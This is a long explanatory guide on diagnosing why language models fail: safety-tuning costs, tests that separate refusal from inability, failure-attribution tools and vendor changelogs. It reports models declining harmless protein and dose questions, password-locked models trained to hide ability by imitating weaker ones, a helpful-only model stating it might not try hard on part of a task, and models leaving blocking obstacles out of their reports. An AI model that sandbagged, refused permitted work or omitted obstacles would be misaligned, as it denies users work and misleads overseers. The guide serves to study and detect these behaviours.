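### Whether safety tuning makes models less capable

Safety tuning can also reduce a model's ability at tasks unrelated to safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. One version used short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other used examples with long reasoning from an existing dataset, SafeChain.

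| Version | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (advanced science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but also halved the average reasoning score. The damage from SafeChain was much smaller and is less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% means three fewer correct answers. On another model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by one point.

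The short examples may have taught the model to stop thinking early, which could have hurt its mathematics whatever the examples were about. Training another copy on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would help to show whether the short reasoning or the safety content was responsible. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability, so short reasoning is probably not the whole explanation.

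Jiang and colleagues, who created the SafeChain dataset, found that training on it improved reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues got the opposite result, but they used only a sample of its harmful questions, which may partly explain the disagreement. Researchers have also reduced the loss of reasoning ability by merging models, or by freezing the parts of a model most important for reasoning while they tune it for safety. A 2025 survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, concludes that such methods help but that a slight loss remains.

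*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the loss from safety tuning as the drop in a model's reasoning score after the tuning. Customers of a closed model can't measure this drop because they have only the tuned version. Vendors may also mix safety training with training for other skills, as DeepSeek reported doing for R1, so the drop in a commercial model could be quite different from the drop in these experiments.

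Developers therefore can't always treat "cannot" and "will not" as alternatives. Safety tuning might make a model worse at arithmetic in every subject, leaving it unable to do some calculations. The tests below would correctly show a lack of ability, but not that safety tuning had caused it.

### Tests on harmless tasks

Developers can learn more from comparing tasks than from questioning the model. The tests below are for harmless work. If a vendor restricts the task, the developer needs to apply for access regardless of the test results.

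The developer should use tasks with checkable answers and record whether the model was right, was wrong or declined on each attempt. It also helps to know that the tasks aren't too hard for the model. When Anthropic tested its cybersecurity safeguards, it chose tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to a refusal or block rather than a lack of ability.

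| Test | Result that suggests unwillingness | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the sensitive words | The model does the neutral version and declines the other | The new words make the task easier |
| Try the same skill in a neutral subject | It succeeds there | It has the skill but lacks knowledge of the original subject |
| Add worked examples to the prompt | It begins to answer correctly | The examples supply the method or the answer |
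| Try other snapshots | An older version does the task | The versions differ in ability, or the vendor changed a classifier |
| Compare base and tuned open-weight models | The base model does the task | Tuning changed much more than caution |
| Fine-tune, where the vendor permits it | A few examples restore good work | The training taught a new skill |

The first test uses minimal pairs, which are hard to write well. In one set from the protein study, the prompt about a human protein asks for a design that binds at "low-nanomolar" strength, while the prompt about a toxin asks for tighter, "sub-nanomolar" binding. The two prompts also name different software. These differences probably didn't cause many refusals, but they could affect a test of answer quality. A developer can avoid the problem by writing one template and replacing only the sensitive term.

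Developers can also make a larger change to the prompt by replacing the sensitive subject with a neutral one. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses this comparison to argue that a model's refusals on topics sensitive to its vendor weren't due only to a lack of information. The same model readily analysed and speculated about neutral topics without inside knowledge. This is good evidence that the model had the general skill. It is weaker evidence that the model could have answered any particular question, because a model can be good at analysing companies in general and still know little about one of them.

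The sensitive and neutral requests that a developer compares have to test the same skill. In the protein study, the Anthropic models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme, even for harmless human proteins. A developer who compared a sensitive enzyme design with a neutral structure prediction would be changing the skill as well as the sensitivity of the request, both of which affect refusals.

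A worked example can give the model too much help. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if it shows it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. In a test of translating French words, for example, the prompt could reasonably ask the model to act as a professional translator, but not include a French dictionary. In the clinic's case, an example that shows how to lay out a calculation would be fair, but one that uses the same syrup and the same child's weight would give away the answer.

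Comparing the model with an older snapshot is useful when the complaint begins after an upgrade. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically in the protein study. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them about harmless proteins, and it didn't start answering any that Opus 4.6 had usually refused. The newer model is unlikely to have lost the ability to discuss exactly those proteins. But the comparison can't show whether Anthropic had changed the model's training or the classifiers around it.

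A base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, often continues a question instead of answering it. Greenblatt and colleagues found that one of their small base models often made no meaningful attempt at a task until they had trained it on examples. A low score from a base model may therefore mean only that it didn't treat the prompt as a task. A high score is more informative, but it doesn't show that refusal explains the post-trained model's failure, because post-training changes a model's style, format and use of tools as well as its caution.

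Of the six tests, fine-tuning provides the strongest evidence when it works with very few examples, because so few can't teach the model much. With thousands of examples, the developer can't tell whether the training revealed a skill or created it. In either case, the developer should test the model on new questions, because it may repeat memorised answers to the ones it was trained on.

### A worked example

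Suppose the clinic's developer finds that the new model often declines dose questions and suspects it is unwilling to answer them. A colleague thinks the model can't read small print and do the calculation. They prepare three sets of ten questions, each with a different photograph.

The original questions show a medicine bottle and ask for a child's dose. The neutral version of each question replaces the medicine with paint pigment but keeps the same numbers and print size. If the concentrate contains 120 mg in 5 ml and an 18-kilogram batch of paint needs 15 mg per kilogram, the answer is still 11.25 ml. The harder neutral questions are also about pigment, but the print is smaller and the model has to add the weights of two tubs first.

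Before running any tests, developers write down what each explanation predicts. If the model can answer but has been trained to refuse, they expect it to get 90% of the matched neutral questions and 70% of the harder questions right. If it lacks the ability, they expect 30% and 20%.

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Neutral twin | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Harder neutral | 6 | 4 | 0 |

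A likelihood ratio compares how probable the results are under the two explanations. Each right answer on a neutral twin multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.3, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.7:

(0.9/0.3)⁸ × (0.1/0.7)² ≈ 134

The neutral twins' results are therefore about 134 times as probable if the model is unwilling as they are if it is unable.

The colleague might object that the twins were easier, perhaps because paint labels are less crowded than medicine labels. In that case, a model that struggles with medicine labels might still get 70% of the twins right, and the calculation changes:

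(0.9/0.7)⁸ × (0.1/0.3)² ≈ 0.8

A ratio close to 1 favours neither explanation, so the twins no longer help. This is why the harder questions are worth including. They have smaller print and an extra step, so a model that can't read the medicine labels should still do badly on them:

(0.7/0.2)⁶ × (0.3/0.8)⁴ ≈ 36

Multiplying 36 by the unrounded 0.83 gives about 30. If the colleague had originally thought inability ten times as likely as unwillingness, the odds would now be about three to one in favour of unwillingness. This conclusion is much more modest than the one based on 134, and probably more realistic.

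Even this assumes that the ten questions in each set are separate pieces of evidence. If all the photographs show the same label design, one lucky feature of that design could affect every answer. Developers also have to make their predictions before they see the results, because choosing them afterwards can make the ratio look much larger.

The ratio compares only the explanations that the developer included. The company's line "Do not give medical advice" or a classifier would also produce refusals about medicine and none about paint. The developer can test the line's effect by rerunning the original questions in a test copy without it, and can check for a classifier by looking for a refusal marker in the responses. The developer can also type out the medicine labels. If the model still declines when it has the strength in plain text, the small print in the photographs isn't the reason.

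The model seems to be inaccurate as well as unwilling. It got two of the ten neutral twins wrong, although it had no apparent reason to hold back on questions about paint. With so few questions, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, but even 3% would be alarming for children's medicine.

### Why failure doesn't prove inability

A model that fails at a task may do better with a prompt that nobody has tried. Researchers call the search for a model's full ability "elicitation."

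Greenblatt and colleagues tested elicitation on models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model good at programming learned to write code like a much worse 1-billion-parameter model. Someone without the password would see sincere-looking attempts full of mistakes, with no refusal to suggest that the model could do better.

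Worked examples in the prompt may not reveal an ability that a model has been trained to hide. For a test of general knowledge, researchers put a correctly answered question in every prompt and trained the model to still answer badly unless the prompt contained a password.

Fine-tuning worked much better. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example contains less information. Training on one recognisable group of problems also improved the model's answers to other problems.

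But fine-tuning didn't always restore the model's full performance. When the examples were often wrong, performance stayed below the model's real level no matter how many the researchers used. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, performance stayed well below that level even with good examples. If a developer fine-tunes a model and it still fails, the examples may have been poor or the model may have learned little from them.

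These models were artificial, and few natural cases of hidden ability are well documented. Greenblatt and colleagues mention one from 2022, in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A developer could accidentally cause something similar with a system prompt that describes the product's users as beginners.

Even vendors can't completely rule out unwillingness as the reason a model does poorly on a task. Anthropic measures dangerous abilities using "helpful-only" versions of its models, in which it has trained away the usual tendency to avoid harm. It had a model screen 2,440 transcripts from tests of Mythos 5 and of its helpful-only version, and researchers reviewed the nine that were flagged. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but decided to make a full effort. In two others, it expressed an intention not to try very hard at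 one part of a harmful biology task.

Anthropic found no refusals in these cases and no clear sign that the work was worse. It concluded that the hesitation probably had little effect on its results but made them somewhat less certain. Anthropic could notice the hesitation because it had the model's full reasoning, which its customers don't get.

Developers still have to decide when to stop trying. A result such as "it misread 31 of 40 labels at high effort, with typed examples and full-size photographs" gives others something to check and improve on, though it doesn't prove that the model can't read the labels. It may still be enough for a product decision. If another model already reads the labels reliably, a clinic doesn't need to know whether some undiscovered prompt would work with the first one.

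## Tools for locating the cause

To test for trained-in caution or lack of ability, developers need to know what the model received and what it sent back, but often nobody kept a record. Most diagnostic tools either supply that record, compare several records, or use a model to interpret one.

### Logs and traces

A log records events such as requests and errors. A trace links the events that belong to one task, so a developer can follow the nurse's question from the photograph to the final answer. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, partly because it stores every prompt, reply, command and result in order.

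The causes covered so far suggest what a record should contain.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The complete request, after the harness has assembled it | A missing photograph or an unwanted instruction |
| The model requested and the model that answered | A fallback or a silent switch |
| Reasoning effort, temperature and library versions | A changed default |
| The raw response, including its stop reason | A classifier's refusal, or an answer that the company's own code discarded |
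| Each tool call, with its arguments and raw result | A tool failure that the model misread |
| The time and the vendor's request number | A match with an incident on the vendor's status page |

For the clinic's assistant, these records would contain children's health information, so the company might be able to keep them only briefly.

Even a complete trace can show that a command succeeded when it did nothing. In one of the runs Jiang and colleagues studied, GPT-5 correctly worked out that it could fix a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, by sorting a list of numbers. It tried to add the line with a text-replacement command, but the pattern matched nothing in the file, so the command changed nothing and still returned the code for success. When the tests kept failing, GPT-5 wrote that the error had persisted "even after sorting" and switched to a worse fix. If the harness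 had also recorded which files changed after each command, a developer could have found the fault quickly.

### Comparing edited prompts

A trace shows only what happened in one run. To find out what would have happened if one thing had been different, the developer has to change that thing and run the request again.

ChainForge, a research tool from 2023, made such comparisons easier. The user writes a prompt with blanks and lists the values to try in each one. ChainForge sends every combination to the chosen models and shows the answers side by side. If one of the values is empty, the comparison is an ablation. The clinic's developer could test the prompt with and without "Do not give medical advice", with a photograph and with typed text, on the old model and the new one. At 30 runs each, these eight combinations would take 240 requests.

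ChainForge's users have to think of the edits themselves. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system in which a model chooses the edits. CHIVE collects 30 answers to a prompt, and a model looks for unexpected behaviour in them and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new answers for each edit. A separate model answers the same question about every response, so the standard can't drift during the investigation.

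In one case, Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite the parameter names, the function picks a whole number from zero to one less than the first value, then adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, and CHIVE tested whether the parameter names were responsible.

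| Share of answers with the wrong range | Second name is `min` | Second name is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| First name is `max` | 87% | 7% |
| First name is neutral | 17% | 3% |

Changing either name removes most of the errors. A developer who changed only the first name would attribute a fall of 70 percentage points to it, and one who changed only the second would attribute a fall of 80 points to that name. The two falls add up to far more than 87 because most of the errors occur only when both names are present.

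CHIVE also ruled out some other explanations. The error was just as common when Gemma saw the function without the rest of the script. A comment explaining what the two values really did lowered the error rate only to 73%, so better documentation would not have fixed the problem.

CHIVE comes close to identifying which part of a change affected the model's behaviour. None of the tools that Liang and colleagues checked could do this. An investigation costs $1 to $2, plus the cost of running the model under study. However, CHIVE is research code, and it looks only for behaviours that occur in at least 30% of answers. Developers need more runs to study rarer faults. For example, if the clinic's assistant declined three of 30 requests before an edit and none of 30 afterwards, a difference that large would occur about 24% of the time even if the edit had no effect.

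### A debugging procedure

*A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) arranges tests like these into a four-phase procedure. The developer first establishes where the failure is most visible, without trying to explain it. The second phase is to collect evidence, either test cases and a way to score them or an agent's logged steps. The developer then sorts the failures by features such as subject, length and format to look for patterns. Finally, the developer changes the prompt, settings, scoring or training data and runs the tests again, so that each change also tests the suspected cause.

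The researchers work at IBM, which trains its own Granite models, but their examples show that outside developers can use parts of the procedure too, such as checking the scoring. When several models did badly on the same part of a benchmark for answering questions from documents, the researchers suspected the benchmark. The questions might just have been hard, so they also compared the automatic grades with human experts' grades. They then corrected the reference answers and the grading method, and correctness scores for four models rose by 14 to 16 percentage points.

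An outsider who finds a pattern can't always find its cause. Granite's code completions were mostly right but badly indented. The researchers traced this to the training data, which IBM had split at natural boundaries in the code, so the pieces the model learned to fill in rarely contained indentation. When they retrained with the data split at random points, the success rate on single lines rose from 15% to 72%. Part of the gain may have come from retraining a different version of the model from the one they first tested. A customer could have noticed the bad indentation and corrected it in their own software, but couldn't have learned how IBM had split the data.

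The procedure also includes a "glass-ceiling test" to check whether the model lacks the ability to do the task. The developer trains the model on the test questions and then tests it on them again. Granite 3.1 8B wrote correct queries in GraphQL, a language for requesting data, about 20% of the time, and better prompts raised this only to 27%. After training that included the test questions, it scored 96%. The researchers concluded that the model had seen too little GraphQL in training.

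A model can score 96% by memorising the answers. The test is more informative when the model still fails, because that suggests a deeper limit. Two other results support the researchers' conclusion better. Training on 10,000 other examples raised the score to 50%, and mixing those examples into about a million general ones raised it to 60%.

### The decisive error in an agent's run

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a wrong answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* qualifies if

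*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ˒ᵗ⁾) = 0

where τ⁽ⁱ˒ᵗ⁾ is the same run with a correct action at step *t* and later steps adjusted to follow from it. If several mistakes qualify, the decisive error is the one with the smallest *t*.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. Another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in that table at step 16, and the system answered five instead of six at step 19. The decisive error is at step 16, although correcting step 19 would also have fixed the answer.

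Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the decisive errors and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models then tried to find the same errors by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly halving the log and keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

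Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They found the exact step that caused the failure in 43% to 52% of the shorter runs and 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which averaged 29 steps. The percentages for the longer runs are consistent with a sample of only 28. If that was the sample size, the best and worst models differed by four runs.

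DeFA, a method developed by Deng and colleagues, first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. With three different models, it found the exact step that caused the failure in 49% to 53% of all the Who&When runs, compared with 15% to 18% when the same models read the whole log at once. But if an answer within three steps counts as correct, reading the whole log at once did about as well with two of the three models. A developer who would read the neighbouring steps anyway therefore gains less from DeFA than one who needs the exact step.

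For long runs, even a text search can be a reasonable start. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scored each step for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. This found 17% of the errors in Who&When's longer runs, matching GPT-4o. In the shorter runs, it found 13%, compared with GPT-4o's 30%.

### AgentScope

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing with Insights* that a model reading a raw log tends to confuse symptoms with causes. Their tool, AgentScope, splits the diagnosis into three stages.

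It first turns the log into a graph. Each point represents a step and records the agent's role, the step's purpose, what the agent did, and signals such as missing information or a claim to have finished. Lines show which steps depend on others.

AgentScope then checks the graph for violations of invariants, which are conditions that a sound run should meet. It looks for ten kinds of failure, including repeating steps without progress, stopping too early, ignoring available information and calling a tool incorrectly. For a mismatch between purpose and action, the violation is

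there is an action step *t* for which aligned(purpose at *t* − 1, action at *t*) is false

A language model checks whether what the agent did matches what it set out to do. They would not match if the clinic's agent set out to read the strength on a label but then searched the web for typical doses. This check is much narrower than finding out why the run failed.

In the last stage, a model reviews all the violations and the full run, then chooses the violation that best explains the bad outcome. This may not be the earliest violation.

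Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on Who&When and on their own benchmark, AgentErrata, which contains 303 runs with deliberately inserted failures. Each cell below gives the exact-step accuracy of the better of two simple methods, followed by AgentScope's. None of the methods had access to the correct answer to the agent's original task.

| Model used for diagnosis | AgentErrata | Who&When, shorter runs | Who&When, longer runs |
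|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.9%, 30.0% | 16.7%, 28.6% | 17.2%, 22.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.3%, 31.4% | 25.4%, 25.4% | 24.1%, 22.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.8%, 35.0% | 34.1%, 36.5% | 15.5%, 25.9% |

AgentScope did far better than other methods on its creators' benchmark but had no advantage on Who&When with GPT-5.1. Its highest reported accuracy, 77.8%, counts any answer within three steps of the right one as correct.

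Bi and colleagues attribute the near-ties on Who&When partly to its labels, which usually mark the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most damaging one. In one run, the label marks step 4, where a browsing agent made a plausible start by retrieving a page of search results but didn't extract the details it needed. By steps 11 and 15, the agent was clicking the same page repeatedly. The run stopped when a content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent.

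A better browsing instruction might have fixed step 4, a limit on repeated clicks might have stopped the loop, and the harness could have handled the filter's error. A tool that identifies only one step hides the other two problems from the developer.

Some failures have no faulty step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. A tool that always identifies a faulty step would wrongly attribute these failures to the agent.

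### Inserted errors and natural ones

Researchers can avoid arguments over labels by inserting an error themselves. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures made this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed.

But inserting an error can leave other traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays text-based games. A simple classifier given the words of only one step at a time found the faulty step in every run. GPT-4.1, given whole runs, found it in 58.8%. In all but one of the runs, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on the labels scored nearly 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

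Another benchmark, AFTraj, contains both inserted and natural failures. A similar classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Results on natural failures are therefore a better guide for a developer choosing a tool. AgentErrata's failures are also inserted, although Xu and Gao did not examine that benchmark.

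Rerunning a failed task gives stronger evidence of the cause than reading its log. Deng and colleagues list several methods that replay a run with a step corrected. The developer also needs to restart from the same step without the correction, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt by luck. If four of ten restarts succeed without the correction and six of ten succeed with it, that is weak evidence that the step caused the failure. The developer also needs a test copy of anything the agent can change during a restart, such as a database.

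### Labelling failures by hand

Jiang and colleagues diagnosed model failures by hand. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 attempt each of 100 problems from GitHub three times. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed. Three of the researchers inspected the failures independently and discussed any disagreements.

They grouped the problems by project and, within each project, began with the problems that had the fewest failures, so that they learned its conventions before reaching the hard cases. For each failure, they compared the model's code with the human developers' fix. If the difference didn't explain the failure, they restored the project to its earlier state and read the surrounding code. They then read the log to find the first point where the model departed from an approach that could have worked. When the code passed the model's own test but failed the official one, they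 examined the official test. Finally, they gave each failure a single label.

Mistakes in choosing and working out the fix accounted for 90 failures, and misunderstanding the problem accounted for 71. Only 17 came from missing some of the places that needed changing, and four came from faulty edits like the one in scikit-learn. The other 61 involved the official tests, and in 40 of those the researchers judged that the tests had rejected a reasonable solution. In one case, Gemini passed an option to Python as two pieces of text, which works, but the test accepted only a single piece. Counting those 40 as successes would raise the overall success rate from 73% to 77.4%.

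These models are now old, so the proportions may have changed, but the method still works. It requires a correct fix for comparison, which developers of a new product often lack. Repeated attempts help separate unreliability from lack of ability. Claude solved 16 of the 100 problems in only one or two of its three attempts, so it had at least some ability on those problems.

### Asking the model or looking inside it

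Reading logs is slow, so developers may ask the model why it failed instead. Those with an open-weight model can also use interpretability tools, which are meant to translate the numbers inside a model into something people can understand. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to test whether either kind of explanation helps.

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Another model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, first without help and then with one of three tools. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's internal state; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that state in words;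 and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it into labelled features.

Each score below is the chance that a true claim about Gemma received a higher probability than a false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
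| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the cause outright for only three of 479 true claims.

The autoencoder could also mislead. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

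Interpretability tools may do better at other jobs, such as finding the step where a run failed. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of small open-weight models. The classifiers identified the failing step in 37% to 48% of the shorter runs in the Who&When benchmark, compared with at most 24% for the models themselves. But the classifiers were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so they may have relied on superficial clues like those Xu and Gao found elsewhere.

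The models' own explanations did not help other models predict the effects of edits either. Karvonen and colleagues then trained two Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weaker readers but misled the strongest ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

Training models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour worked better, and brought them close to Opus's accuracy. To check whether the models relied on inside knowledge, the researchers trained two small models to predict both their own behaviour and each other's. The two were equally accurate at predicting either model's behaviour. An earlier study found that models had some advantage in predicting themselves in a narrower setting. Still, developers who want ideas about a cause can probably do as well by showing the log to a different model.

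### Guessing a cause and testing it

Karvonen and colleagues argue that developers rarely lack ideas about why a model misbehaves, though supporters of interpretability tools often recommend the tools as a source of such ideas, even if the ideas need checking. They took four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of strange behaviour, and had two older Claude models guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. For every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least six of ten tries. In one case, a model kept giving a wrong answer even though its reasoning had reached the right one, because it had memorised the wrong answer in training.

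The researchers expect that a leading model can nearly always guess roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 tries. Telling which guess is right is harder. There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier.

The idle-session bug in Claude Code is a partial counterexample, because outside developers had little reason to suspect it. A model asked for 100 possible causes might have listed it, but the developers would then have had 100 ideas to test, and most can test only a few. It is better to start with a quick test that rules out a whole layer, such as sending the same request without the harness, than with a long list of specific guesses.

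### What reasoning text can still show

Developers can learn more from what a model's written reasoning includes than from what it omits. If the reasoning gives the syrup's strength as 12 mg, the developer knows to check the photograph. If it mentions a rule against medical advice, the developer can look for that rule in the request and remove it in a test.

A factor that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning may still have caused its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been "a big hit". The main cause was the show's position at the top of the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 answers.

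In another test, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model described the peace-seeking historical Wilson in 29 of 30 answers, and 27 of the 30 reasoning texts did not discuss how to portray him. Replacing his name with an invented one cut that number of answers from 29 to three in 30. Neither cause was apparent from the full reasoning, and customers of the major vendors usually see only a summary of it.

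The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A short or empty reasoning text is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped a step.

Final answers can leave out important facts too. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, but developers with their own harness would have to write similar instructions. They can also have the harness log every failed attempt to open a file and show the log to the user with the model's answer.

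## What vendors publish about intended behaviour, limits and changes

A developer depends on what the vendor has published to learn whether the vendor wanted the clinic's assistant to decline a question. A log can show only that the assistant declined, and repeated tests can add how often it does so.

| Document | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural specification: a public statement of how a vendor's models should behave | Whether the vendor intended a behaviour | Whether the model complies |
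| System card: a report on tests, limits and safeguards at release | How the model did on the vendor's tests at launch | How it does on other tasks, or after later changes |
| Changelog: a dated list of changes | Whether the vendor announced a change when the trouble began | Changes the vendor didn't announce |
| Deprecation notice: a warning that a vendor will withdraw a model | How long a snapshot will stay available | Whether the replacement behaves the same way |

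Developers can easily infer too much from a single document. A model may not help nurses with doses even if its specification includes that instruction. Similarly, a low refusal rate in a system card doesn't show that the remaining refusals were mistakes.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the August 18 edition of its Model Spec was in force. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, so anyone who checks Astra against the current text is using a version written after the model came out. There have been eight editions since May 2024, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a comparison of the two latest editions by the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞. Even the right edition describes a goal, because OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

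### Changelogs

OpenAI's changelogs range from very helpful to nearly empty. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier. It specified the kind of task affected and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the clinic had just switched to Luna, its developer would have had good reason to suspect the bug when the assistant misread labels. The entry doesn't give the size of the effect, so the developer would still have had to measure it.

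The October 7 entry for `chat-latest` records only that the model behind the name had changed. It doesn't describe any difference in behaviour.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which mostly cover ChatGPT, describe a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API as an improvement in "response style and quality". They use the same phrase for a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant. Both entries add a little about tone and layout, but neither gives a test result or mentions refusals. A developer whose assistant began declining questions in the week of an update couldn't tell from these entries whether the update was a likely cause.

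In an entry from March, OpenAI wrote that a new version of GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. This suggests that OpenAI hadn't wanted some of the earlier version's caution, though the entry doesn't list the subjects affected or the size of the reduction.

Sometimes only a vendor's own account can show whether a change was deliberate. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because users preferred faster answers. It accidentally shortened the Extended setting as well, and restored it 25 days later. A user timing responses might have detected all three reductions but could not have told which one was accidental. OpenAI's entry doesn't give the size of any of the reductions.

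Anthropic has explained its worst quality problems in postmortems published weeks after the problems began. It also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, which don't apply to the API. Google's changelog for the Gemini API mainly lists launches, shutdowns and alias changes.

Changes to safeguards are the hardest to follow. OpenAI told developers at Astra's launch that its monitoring could stop an agent's conversation for review, and since June 2026 a dashboard has shown them which of their requests were blocked, sorted by the user identifiers they send. But between June and early November, the API changelog lists no change in how strict any of these checks were. OpenAI may not have adjusted them in that time, but it seems more likely that it doesn't list such adjustments.

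### Deprecation notices

Developers usually read deprecation notices to plan a migration, but the notices also show how long the old snapshot will be available. Rerunning a failed request on that snapshot is one of the best ways to find out whether the new one caused the failure.

The length of notice before a model is withdrawn depends on the product. OpenAI gave API customers six months' notice before withdrawing four transcription models. ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice before losing GPT-4o in February 2026. A July 31 notice in *Белешке о издању*, the Serbian edition of OpenAI's release notes, gave people who sign in to Codex with ChatGPT one month before they lost GPT-5.4. The model stayed available through the API. The notice names a replacement and lists places where the old model's name might remain, such as saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Anthropic promises at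 least 60 days' notice for its publicly released models.

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. Someone who returned to an old conversation and found that the assistant's manner had changed would have needed the withdrawal notice to know why.

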